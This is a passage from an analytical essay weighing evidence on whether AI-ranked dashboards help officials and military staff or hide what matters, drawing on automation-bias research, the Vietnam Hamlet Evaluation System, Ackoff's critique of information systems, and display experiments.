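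It is unclear who the 2,000 were. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes the cell that pursued fleeting targets in Iraq as one part of the Combined Air Operations Center on the Arabian Peninsula. The whole center also chose targets and munitions, planned routes and directed nearly 1,700 aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Shock air forces hit Iraq*. If the 2,000 included people across the center, many of them were doing work that the corps' 20 never attempted. The 20 had help too. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in developing Maven, and nobody has published a count of everyone who supported the 20 during the exercises.

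In the 2003 operation, coalition aircraft attacked 156 targets that the military classed as time-sensitive, because they might soon disappear, and 686 "dynamic" ones, such as those that moved (Air Force Magazine, 2003). That averages at least 20 targets a day, since the air command published its statistics in the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003) on 30 April, about six weeks after the war began. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) noted that the Air Force's report did not assess the accuracy of any of the bombs. Even if the corps matched the cell's pace, that would therefore be little evidence of whether either group hit the right things.

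We also can't credit the whole saving to AI. Almost twenty years separated the two groups, and Georgia Tech (2026) attributes recent American military successes to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, analysing targets and coordinating operations. Maven also did several jobs. It gave artillery staff easier access to satellite data, highlighted images for analysts to review and carried requests electronically from analysts to commanders to firing units. Sending a request electronically saves labour even if no machine has ranked anything. Without a breakdown of the figure, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from prioritisation.

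The claim has become stronger as people have repeated it. In 2024, Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported it much as Probasco had written it. Two years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had done targeting work that "required" 2,000 in 2003, and used "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for improving other military tasks. They cited only the 2024 paper for the comparison.

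The reduction in staff may still have been large. Even if only 200 of the 2,000 did comparable work, the corps managed with a tenth of the staff. But the figure doesn't measure whether those 20 people noticed as much as the larger staff would have. The Air Force's DASH experiments are closer to a fair test because they compared teams with and without AI on the same kind of task.

### Speed, delay and unread reports

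Critics object that counts of data feeds, targets and staff show speed and throughput but don't directly measure how well an official understands the situation. A general could approve a thousand targets in an hour without being able to say why the enemy had moved its guns. Most of the figures also come from the officers who are adopting the systems. CSET is independent of the Army, but its comparison with 2003 seems to have relied on what people involved with Maven told it.

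Supporters reply that delay kills people too. At the upper end of Carpenter's estimate, almost one missile or drone would arrive every minute, and a commander who waited until she fully understood the attack would be too late to stop it. Delay is also dangerous in slower emergencies. If Thursday's rain may bring down the dam, a careful assessment on Friday won't help the villages below.

This reply works best where people know in advance what the machine should look for. An incoming missile is a familiar object with a limited number of possible responses, so a system can be both fast and right. The seepage message is harder because its importance depends on the rain, the age of the dam and who lives downstream. Speed helps the minister only if the software flags the message as important.

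Supporters also point out that unread reports are already hidden. Even without AI, most of the six hundred items never reach the minister's folder, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that military mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Critics who worry about what software omits should be equally worried about the reports nobody has opened.

That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that the software leaves out less, or that what it leaves out matters less, because none of these figures measures how many important items either method missed. A staff that has opened 200 of 600 reports also knows that 400 are unread, and someone may go back to them later. Once software has processed all 600, the staff has no set of unread reports to go back to. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want the armed forces to use more of these systems, fear that officers will then check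 less themselves because they believe the machine "already cross-checks everything".

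## The case that machine prioritisation hides what matters

Critics of AI dashboards fear that officers will check less once a machine does the reading. They also object that the software's design influences a decision before the official makes it. *AI Enabled Decisions* (E-International Relations, 2022) compares this influence to a recipe that calls for chilli powder instead of nutmeg.

The critics make six separate claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others. Several are also true of a private office staffed entirely by people.

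### A missing alert leaves nothing to check

If the dashboard wrongly reports that a dam is failing, the minister's private secretary can find the error by telephoning the water authority, but he has no reason to call if the dashboard omits a real failure.

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that if a sensor can't detect hidden objects, their absence from its data doesn't prove they aren't there. Holland Michel adds that this kind of uncertainty is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to convey to a user. A map can show a doubtful sighting in grey, but it can't mark something the system has no record of.

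In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for a Taliban compound. According to the ICRC report, one contributing cause was a failure to load the list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system. This was a human error, but it left the system without an entry for the hospital that might have alerted the crew to their mistake.

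People can sometimes catch an omission if they know what a tool leaves out. In June 2015 an airstrike on a bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The software that estimated civilian harm beforehand did not allow for secondary explosions. A military official reportedly said later that anyone who knew the target was a car-bomb factory had no good reason to assume the estimate was accurate.

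The claim is therefore right about a single missing item but too strong as a general rule. The minister can't check an alert she never received, but her office can learn which kinds of danger its software doesn't cover and search the items the software rejected.

Senior officials also can't see what human staff leave out. Supporters of machine prioritisation could add that software can store every rejected item with its score, while a duty officer may not remember what he discarded days earlier. This is an advantage, but only for information that reached the software.

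### A tool that is usually right teaches people to stop looking

In their 2024 brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road safety regulator later concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

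Good performance can cause this inattention. The ICRC report cites research finding that, after a long run of correct outputs, people underestimate the chance that the next one will be wrong, even if they know the error rate. A single mistake can have the opposite effect and cause algorithm aversion.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people overlooked problems when an automated system failed to flag them, though those systems did not use AI. It also describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people who labelled data with AI assistance were less likely to correct its mistakes if this took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. The experiment is weaker evidence about dashboards, because the participants could see the wrong suggestion. A minister has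 nothing to examine when a warning is missing, and searching for it would usually take her more effort.

Checking less can be reasonable when a tool improves, if the improvement makes up for the lost checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dashboard drops one important item every 10 days, and an aide who reads the rejected items each day catches four out of five of these. The office then loses one important item every 50 days. It buys a new dashboard that drops one only every 40 days. The aide almost never finds anything, so he stops looking, and the office now loses one every 40 days, which is slightly worse than before. If the new dashboard dropped one every 100 days, the office would be better off even without any checking.

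A dashboard hides more than it reveals if people's checking declines faster than its accuracy improves. Critics have good evidence that checking declines, but they rarely measure checking and accuracy in the same office.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the best reply, although she shares the worry. Writing for Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, she warns that systems that reduce cognitive load also encourage people to hand over too much of their judgement. She adds that complex military systems have increasingly shielded people from large amounts of data, partly by design. But she supports adopting AI and gives an example in which relying on the machine is safer. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer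 sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. Kahn also led the 2024 brief, so the two publications aren't independent support.

It is much harder to establish that a minister should leave prioritisation to a dashboard than that a pilot should keep her hands off the controls during a catapult launch. This is because launches happen the same way many times and a bad one is immediately obvious, whereas a minister's mornings vary and the dashboard's mistakes may take months to appear.

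Speed makes AI output even harder to check. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that AI used in targeting can produce judgements faster than anyone can question them. The article concludes that Western armed forces can't maintain their current form of human oversight at that pace and should redesign it.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, are more concerned about the effect over a whole career. They start from *coup d'œil*, the term the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated practice in judging for themselves. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers who keep deferring to software will get less of this practice, and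 their ability will erode.

Generals have always had staffs to read for them. The junior officers who do that reading learn to tell a worrying report from a routine one, and some of them become generals. When software filters the reports instead, future generals do not get that training.

There is some evidence that skills can fade this way. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it, but they say long-term evidence is scarce. This loss matters most if the software fails or misses something, and less if it keeps working and performs better than the doctors did.

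### New and unmeasured dangers rank low

Software can only score importance using things it can count. The ICRC report explains that a system which labels an object a "threat" has only found that the object resembles earlier threats. Any system that predicts events assumes that the factors which preceded them before will do so again. A serious danger may therefore score low if it has no precedent or if nobody has measured it.

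The same report describes SKYNET, an American system that used people's locations and telephone records to estimate whether they belonged to Al Qaeda. It gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of membership than many actual members. An error like this can harm the innocent man, but the ranking also hid actual members, because anyone working down the list from the top would have reached the journalist before many of them.

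Measurement can also reinforce itself. If analysts have searched one district more than another, a tool may display more threats there, and its users may conclude that the district is more dangerous, while a district that nobody has searched will look safe.

Supporters can answer that software can learn what is normal and flag departures from it, rather than look only for copies of past disasters. This might work well for the minister's dam, since a program that received daily seepage readings could flag the third successive rise more reliably than a tired duty officer. But someone must first have decided to measure seepage and connect the readings to the program. A country also produces many unusual readings every day, so the software would still have to rank them by importance.

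The ICRC report acknowledges that human analysts also depend on the past, but argues that they can draw on context and moral judgement too, which software only approximates. That helps only if they have time to do so, and a duty officer with six hundred items to sort may fall back on rules as crude as the machine's.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to use computers to score how much of the countryside was controlled by the South Vietnamese government and how much by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. In 1966 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the CIA for a better way to measure this, and the Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967. Hamlets were the small settlements that made up a village.

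Each month, American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets, around fifty per adviser. They gave every hamlet 18 grades from A to E, nine for security (including Viet Cong activity and local defences) and nine for development (including local government, health, schooling and the economy). A computer in Saigon turned the results into tables and maps. Officials counted hamlets with an overall grade of A, B or C as "relatively secure", and put those under Viet Cong control in a separate category.

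Because the overall grade was an average, it could hide poor security. A hamlet with a D for all nine security items and a B for all nine development items would average a C and count as relatively secure.

The advisers couldn't inspect fifty hamlets a month, especially the dangerous ones. Most served for about a year and few spoke good Vietnamese, so they relied on interpreters and on Vietnamese district chiefs, who had reasons to want high grades. The advisers also had reason to want them, because the grades measured the progress of a programme they were helping to run. Some later described pressure from their superiors to show improvement. Even if nobody lied, the national total would rise if advisers who hesitated between C and D usually chose C.

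By the end of 1967, the system rated about two-thirds of the population as relatively secure. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than a hundred cities and towns in the Tet Offensive. The monthly forms covered hamlets, so they were a poor guide to an assault on cities. Afterwards the share rated secure fell to about 60%, which suggests the system could record a setback in the countryside once it had happened.

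A 1970 revision gave the advisers less discretion. They answered multiple-choice questions about conditions in each place, and the computer calculated the grades using weights they did not know. By 1971 the system rated more than nine in ten South Vietnamese as relatively secure. Four years later North Vietnam won the war with a conventional invasion, using tanks and regular divisions, which the system was not designed to measure.

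Historians still dispute the value of the figures. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war's statistics at the Pentagon, considered them useful for following trends but not as exact measurements. Gregory Daddis's *No Sure Victory* is more critical, describing an army that collected huge amounts of data without understanding what would show that it was winning. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher have since used the records to study where violence occurred, which would make little sense if the grades were made up. The grades may have been broadly accurate in showing that the insurgency had weakened by 1971, and still have misled anyone who took this to mean that South Vietnam was safe.

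American planners also used the grades to help choose where to bomb. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets whose underlying scores were just above or just below the cut-off between two grades. These hamlets were nearly identical, but those with the lower grade were bombed more, which increased insurgent activity. A planner who saw only the letter grades could not tell how close the scores were.

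This history supports the critics' objections to measurement more than their objections to machines. The grades and their optimism came from people, and the computer combined the grades. The reports officials used before 1967 were looser and also open to wishful thinking. But the system turned thousands of doubtful judgements into a single percentage, which made the doubts hard to see.

### Staff start writing for the dashboard

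People in today's armed forces also adjust what they write to suit software. The ICRC report cites an expert who said operators might word an intelligence request so that the system gives it a higher priority, much as website owners add keywords to rank higher in search results. Planners may also revise a proposed strike until the software's estimate of civilian harm falls. They may do this in good faith, and the revised strike may be safer, but revising it can distract them from asking whether to attack at all.

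Suppose the minister's dashboard gives ten points to any message that mentions deaths. The engineer at the dam learns this and adds "possible deaths" to his next report, which goes to the top of the minister's list. Other officials notice and soon add the phrase even to reports about potholes, so it no longer helps the software pick out the report about the dam.

Critics also predict that other channels will fall out of use. If a minister acts only on what her dashboard shows, they argue, people will stop phoning her office, and the office will stop employing people to answer. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, because the examples in the ICRC report show people adapting to software rather than abandoning other channels.

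However, some proposals would speed up the process. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* recommends using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely sparing the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. It also warns that removing too much expertise and redundancy could create single points of failure. A headquarters might keep all its old reporting channels but lose the people who used to read the reports.

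Supporters can fairly reply that civil servants have always written for their readers. An ambassador who knows that the minister cares about migration will put migration in his first paragraph. But a private secretary may notice when every report suddenly mentions deaths, and discount the phrase, whereas software will go on awarding points for it until somebody changes the rule. Hiding the rule, as the revised Vietnamese system did, makes it harder to exploit, but it also prevents an honest engineer from finding out why his warning was ranked low.

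### Officials who share a ranking share its blind spots

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this problem "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that when armed forces rely on common AI designs, they lose some of the variety in thinking that helps people recognise deception and surprise.

Suppose three ministers have separate staffs, and each staff has a 30% chance of missing a warning. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The government then gives all three the same software, which misses 10% of warnings, and their staffs stop looking elsewhere. Each minister's chance of missing the warning falls from 30% to 10%, but the chance that all three miss it rises from 2.7% to 10%, because they now miss the same warnings.

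This result assumes that the three staffs miss warnings independently. If they all worked from one regional summary, and the duty officer who wrote it had left out the dam, they would all miss the warning. The chance that nobody sees it could then be as high as 30%, and the shared software would be an improvement. People who share training and assumptions can also make the same mistake without any software, as Israel's failure to anticipate the attack of October 2023 suggests.

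A shared ranking also spares officials arguments over conflicting figures. The critics' claim is strongest where the sources that a common platform replaces were independent, and much weaker where they had been copying one another.

### An adversary can learn what the software ignores

An enemy who knows how a system ranks information can try to stay near the bottom of the list. The ICRC report warns that opponents will change their behaviour, sometimes deliberately, making a system trained on their old habits obsolete. They can also feed it false data, for instance by broadcasting fake radio signals. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of military command and control, also warns that manipulated information can undermine decisions.

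Civilian officials also have adversaries who could exploit a dashboard's ranking. If the minister's dashboard ranks border incidents by the number of people involved, smugglers could send people across in pairs so that each crossing ranks low. They could work this out by noticing which crossings brought a response, without breaking into the software.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI changes the consequences of vulnerabilities but doesn't create fundamentally new kinds. Once NATO depends on these systems, it argues, interference with their data or models could impair the alliance's ability to see, decide and act. An enemy can also exploit a human analyst's habits, but the next analyst may have different ones, whereas a trick that fools widely used software could work against every headquarters that relies on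 it.

Software may also be easier to correct. Once its operators discover a deception, they can update every copy, while retraining thousands of analysts would take far longer. But they have to discover it first, and a successful deception produces no alert. This matters more for a general or a border chief, whose opponents learn, than for a minister monitoring hazards such as leaking dams, which don't adapt to avoid detection.

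## Two other views: that design decides, and that officials ignore the tool

Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think the effect of an AI dashboard depends on which task the software takes over and how completely, so they doubt that dashboards have the same general effect wherever officials use them. Some organisation theorists doubt that officials pay much attention to what the screen shows. They argue that offices gather information for many reasons besides making decisions, so a new source of it may change very little. Each group questions an assumption that supporters and critics of dashboards mostly share.

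### Better on ordinary days, worse after a failure

The main evidence for the design view is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, which pooled the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of one kind of task, or if it handled later steps in the sequence from gathering information to carrying out a decision. On this scale, software that hides routine messages is more automated than software that only colours the urgent ones, and software that also proposes an evacuation is more automated still.

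The experiments measured different things, such as how fast people found a fault or how accurately they decided, and few reported the size of their effects. The team therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, and used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, to calculate how closely the two rankings agreed. In the first row of this table, a positive value means people tended to perform better with more automation.

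| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lighter, but not statistically significant |

Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The averages combine very different results. Situational awareness fell in five of the eleven experiments that measured it, didn't change in four and rose in two. Because the method uses ranks, it shows how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not by how much.

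Performance after a breakdown fell most sharply when automation went from interpreting information to recommending or choosing an action. Six experiments compared systems of both kinds, and the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six appear to have measured this, and the same Berlin researchers ran both. Onnasch's team suggested that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation, and so cope better when the machine stops. The team also found no degree of automation low enough to bring benefits without drawbacks.

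This is fairly good news for dashboards, which mainly gather and interpret information. It suggests that a screen rating the dam "at risk" is safer than one telling the minister to evacuate three villages. However, the systems in these experiments broke down completely, and people had to take over the task by hand. A minister whose screen goes blank will ask for the paper folder, but if the screen drops only the engineer's message, she will carry on as usual. The meta-analysis counted such missed alerts under situational awareness, along with questionnaires and several other measures, and its results were most mixed in that category.

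### A challenge from the nuclear control room

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off on licensed nuclear operators working through realistic procedures in a full power-plant simulator. The crews' situational awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier article that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If so, experiments on simple tasks may be a poor guide to a control room, and presumably to a ministry.

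In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis had lacked real operators in complex settings. But they pointed out that in the simulator, a plant valve failed while the software guiding the crews kept working. In the minister's case, this would be like testing whether a working dashboard helps her deal with a leaking dam, which would not show what happens when the dashboard misses the leak.

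They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of how far the software left them out of the loop were consistent with the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues concluded that whether the trade-off applies to complex work remains an open question.

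They were defending their own finding, but their point about the valve is hard to rebut. The nuclear experiment gives some reason to think that automation need not reduce an expert's awareness when it works, but it provides very little information about automation that fails.

David Kaber, who had run several of the 18 experiments, doubted that the model was useful to designers. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

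### What the design view predicts

If the design of a dashboard decides whether it helps officials or hides what matters, highlighting and filtering should have different effects even when the same software ranks the items and makes the same mistakes. Supporters expect both to help, and critics expect both to narrow what officials look at, so neither group has to expect a difference.

Suppose one group of private secretaries uses a version of the minister's dashboard that highlights items, another uses a version that filters them, and both versions rank the dam too low. The design view predicts that the filtering group will finish sooner on most days but find the dam less often. If both groups missed the dam equally often, the critics would have the better case, because the highlighting group would be ignoring unmarked items it could see.

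In the Swedish test with radar operators, the filter helped people when they were busy but made little difference to their performance when they weren't. This fits the claim that there is no single answer. A dashboard's effect could therefore vary between two officials, or between a quiet day and an emergency such as a flood.

### Ackoff's managers

Organisation theorists were sceptical about computerised information long before AI dashboards. In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Ackoff (1967) attacked five assumptions he found behind most computerised information systems. He was an operations researcher, someone who applies mathematics to running organisations, and had seen many of these systems disappoint the companies that bought them.

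Ackoff thought managers suffered more from too much irrelevant information than from too little relevant information, which designers assumed was the main problem, though he agreed that managers often lacked relevant information too. He had seen a daily stock report of about six hundred pages circulated among managers, and he received an average of 43 hours of unsolicited reading a week. If most of an official's folder is irrelevant, software can shorten it considerably without losing much that matters.

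Ackoff tested how much documents could be shortened. He and his colleagues took eight articles from their own field, four that a panel of experts had rated above average and four below. Experienced writers cut each article to two-thirds and then one-third of its length, only by deleting words, and also wrote a short abstract. Graduate students then read one version of an article and took an exam that its author had set. For the above-average articles, students who read the one-third version did as well as those who read the full text, but those who read only the abstract did worse. For the below-average articles, students who read the abstract did best. Only two students read each version of each article, and Ackoff called the sample too small for general conclusions. Still, the result suggests that it may be safe to cut a good report to a third of its length but not to a paragraph.

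Another assumption was that managers know what information they need. Ackoff argued that people who don't understand what they are managing will ask for everything to be safe. Marketing managers at an oil company named almost seventy variables that might predict sales at a new service station. Market researchers added about half as many again and built a forecast from the 35 or so that were statistically significant. A second team made better predictions from traffic flow alone. A dashboard based on what a minister says she wants to see could go wrong in the same way.

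Even the right information may not improve a decision. Ackoff thought many management problems involved too many possibilities for managers to judge by experience and intuition, so they also needed decision rules, or feedback to help them learn from their mistakes. The minister could see the seepage, rainfall and reservoir level side by side on her screen and still be unable to work out when the dam might fail.

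Sharing information does not always help either. Ackoff described a department store that judged its sales department on total sales and its purchasing department on how quickly stock turned over. The sales manager asked for as much stock as he could possibly sell, to avoid running out. The purchasing manager knew this and planned to buy less. When the sales manager found out, he changed his price, and the purchasing manager cut the order again. If this had continued, the store would have bought and sold nothing, so it stopped the two departments from communicating. Ackoff admitted that he had caricatured the case, but it is a useful warning about giving every department the same dashboard while their targets conflict.

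Finally, Ackoff rejected the idea that managers need to know only how to use a system and not how it works. One company had a computer system to control its stock and wanted to replace the equipment with a model costing several times as much. Ackoff plotted some stock levels by hand and found that the program mixed up the maximum stock allowed and the reorder level. By his rough calculation, the system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. The managers could have asked the same simple questions, but felt incompetent to.

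Fifty years later, Lyytinen and Grover (2017), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, credited Ackoff's paper with shattering popular assumptions about how to design and use information systems. Ackoff's paper only partly supports the view that dashboards change little. It explains why more information may not lead to better decisions, but the stock system made things much worse. Ackoff also wanted systems to filter and condense information, so supporters of machine prioritisation could fairly cite him in support, provided that managers learn to evaluate their tools.

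### Information as a sign of competence

Feldman and March (1981) went further in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*. They wrote that people in organisations "ask for reports and do not read them", and observed that organisations gather information and don't use it, request more before they have looked at what they have, and sometimes receive a report only after they have acted.

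Overload explains some of this, but Feldman and March thought other reasons might matter more. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) sets them out. The people who collect information are often not the ones who use it, so they have little reason to stop. Decision-makers know that others will judge them with hindsight, so they try to anticipate every outcome and collect more than they can use. Organisations also gather information to monitor what is going on, and most of it matters only when something needs correcting. People who want a particular decision supply evidence for it, some of it misleading, so sensible officials learn to discount what they are told.

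The argument's most distinctive claim is that gathering evidence makes an official look competent, whether or not she uses it, because people expect a good decision to rest on evidence. The minister might decide on the evacuation by phone with a mayor she trusts, then open the dashboard at the press conference. If an inquiry followed, she could cite it as proof that she had been careful.

This is a theoretical work about organisations in general, and it is better at explaining why officials might leave a dashboard unused than at showing how often they do. Some of the behaviour it describes is also reasonable, since a minister who ignores a flood map in dry weather may study it closely when it rains.

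### What the organisational view predicts

If officials want information mainly for show, they should make the same decisions with or without the dashboard. Supporters expect better decisions and critics fear worse ones, so finding no difference would count against both. A government could test this by giving the dashboard to some departments but not to comparable ones, then comparing their decisions. Counting log-ins would not be enough, because a minister who opens the dashboard before every meeting may only want to look informed.

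Limited evidence suggests that people do disregard these tools. The Pentagon's auditors found few examples of senior leaders who routinely used Advana's non-financial data. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that labels imitating an AI's made no significant difference to Australian cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. Disuse can have simpler causes than symbolism, though, such as poor data or a confusing screen.

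The organisational view is most convincing when applied to the minister's own tablet. It is much weaker for software used earlier in the chain, which affects what she reads even if she never opens a dashboard. Ignoring her own screen may also leave her worse off if it has replaced the paper folder her office used to prepare.

### Where the four views part

Supporters, critics, human factors researchers and organisation theorists disagree about five matters of fact:

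1. Supporters expect people to find more of what matters when a machine ranks their information, while organisation theorists expect it to make little difference to anyone who wasn't looking.
2. Critics expect people to neglect whatever the machine doesn't flag, while the design view expects them to recover more of it if it stays in view.
3. The nuclear experiment suggests that experienced professionals may escape some of the costs of automation seen in students, but critics fear that experts also stop checking a tool that is usually right.
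4. Supporters believe that human staff lose at least as many important items as software does, while critics believe that staff notice unfamiliar dangers that software would rank low.
5. The design view implies that safeguards can keep important items from being lost, while critics doubt that busy officials will use them and organisation theorists suspect that they will be mostly for show.

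## Whether people find more when a machine ranks information

In a simulated air defence exercise, 27 experienced US Navy users watched a crowded map of aircraft and took defensive action against any that posed a serious threat. An algorithm continually rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) found that responses to threats were 25% more timely with dimming than without it. The benefit was greatest for threats in outlying positions, which busy users probably check last.

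Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft users judged significantly threatening, though, so it mainly helped them reach the same conclusions sooner. They distrusted the algorithm and spot-checked its ratings, which they could do because the dimmed aircraft stayed on the screen. Even so, 25 of the 27 users preferred the display with dimming.

This is good evidence for highlighting, because the users were professionals and they worked faster without obviously noticing less. In the interior minister's department, they most resemble the duty officer, who watches reports come in and may have to react within minutes. The minister's own task is harder, because checking a low-ranked report means reading it and perhaps telephoning whoever wrote it, while a trained user can check a dimmed aircraft quickly.

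The Navy also knew in advance what makes an aircraft suspicious. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, give examples such as leaving an air lane, turning inbound, speeding up or switching on a fire control radar, and describe the rules behind the dimming as relatively simple. Nobody could write such a short list of warning signs for everything that might go wrong in a country.

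Navy research on these displays followed the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, by Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, describes a prototype meant to help officers both recognise familiar situations and work out explanations for what they saw. A minister with a leaking dam needs help with explanation more than with recognition, and dimming parts of the display doesn't provide it.

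Removing items from a display may speed up a search as much as dimming them does. *Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays* reports a test in which fifteen air force pilots searched displays with the clutter dimmed, shrunk, turned into dots or removed. The pilots were faster and more accurate with every method than with the full display. But a test like this measures how well people find what is still on the screen, so it can't show the harm done by removing the wrong item.

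### Finding what changed during an interruption

A minister who returns from a two-hour cabinet meeting needs to know what has changed on her screen, but it looks much as it did when she left, and people are surprisingly bad at spotting changes unaided. Smallman and St. John describe two experiments on this problem in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*.

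In the first, undergraduates watched a simplified naval airspace containing either 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes in course, speed or electronic emissions. They did this both while watching continuously and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With a display comparable to the Navy's, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence ratings dropped by 26% after they tried it.

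Smallman and St. John compared this display with three others, all of which used software to detect the changes:

- A table beside the map listed each change in order of time. This improved performance.
- The second display added a red circle on the map around each aircraft that had changed. The circles brought no further improvement.
- The third, called CHEX, had no circles but let users sort the table and select an entry to highlight the aircraft on the map. On the crowded map, users identified changes 80% faster than with the ordinary display and 40% faster than with the circles.

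The failure of the circles matters for dashboards because red marks are an obvious way to draw an official's attention. The circles cluttered the map, and they all looked alike, so they didn't show users where to start. A minister looking at forty items marked in red has the same problem.

The second experiment added an "instant replay" that showed the interrupted period at twenty times normal speed. People using it detected only 60% of significant changes, the same as with no aid. They detected nearly 80% when the replay also marked each change, and all of them when they used CHEX.

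People with CHEX therefore found more, whereas the Navy users had only found things faster. But the experiments assumed that the software would detect the right changes. Smallman and St. John deliberately did not address how it should do so, and the table must have included every change that counted, or nobody could have scored 100% by using it. If the software had detected only half the changes, people who relied completely on the table would have found at most half, fewer than people with no aid found.

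Smallman and St. John were also testing their own invention on students. In later work they used a task closer to office life, in which people supervised a mission while team members sent them messages. An icon showed each message's sender, topic and time. After an interruption, people found information more easily from the icons than from a chat log or notes scattered over the map. Showing new messages at once and hiding older ones worked better than making users open each message, although for the aircraft map St. John and Smallman had favoured hiding details until a user asked for them. This fits the view that the best design depends on the task, even for the same person on the same day.

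### An assistant for a brigade staff

A military headquarters is more like a minister's office than a radar screen is, because commanders also rely on staff to filter reports. In 2004, the US Army introduced the Command Post of the Future, a system that let headquarters staff share maps and documents. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later commissioned an assistant for it, the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). Users taught PAL to do routine jobs and watch for particular events, such as a convoy reaching a checkpoint.

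Fischer's doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Automated Cognitive Assistants on Situational Awareness*, tested PAL on two teams of six. Eleven of the twelve participants were retired soldiers with at least 22 years' service, and both team commanders had led real brigades. Each team acted as a brigade headquarters keeping order in Azerbaijan after a fictional invasion. They had to deal with a new event about every four minutes and report on a significant incident about every ten. One team used PAL for the first two days while the other used the ordinary system, and then they swapped.

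| Measure | With PAL | Without PAL |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on quizzes about the situation | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| Average time to report an incident | 9 min 13 s | 10 min |
| Quality of reports, as rated by experts (5 is best) | 2.89 | 2.53 |
| Participants' own ratings of their system (1 is best) | 1.85 | 2.06 |

All four averages favoured PAL, but Fischer found no statistically significant difference between the two systems. The abstract makes the difference in participants' own ratings look closer to significant than it was, because it presents a p-value of 0.057 as if it compared PAL with the ordinary system. In the results chapter, that p-value compares the first trial with the second, whichever system people were using, so it may show only that they improved with practice.

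Because the teams used PAL in different trials, any effect should make their scores change differently from one trial to the next. For the participants' own ratings, the p-value for that difference was 0.125. If PAL had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight. For the quizzes, the p-value was 0.062, or about one in sixteen, just short of the usual standard of one in twenty. The quizzes are the better measure because they tested what people knew rather than how they felt. Their results suggest that PAL may have improved awareness, but it would take a larger study to be confident.

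In one incident, the team with PAL detained insurgents who were scouting a mosque and so prevented a bombing, while the other team didn't discover the plan in time and lost the mosque. An observer credited PAL with getting detailed intelligence to the team sooner, but one incident isn't enough to separate the effect of the software from the skill or luck of the people using it.

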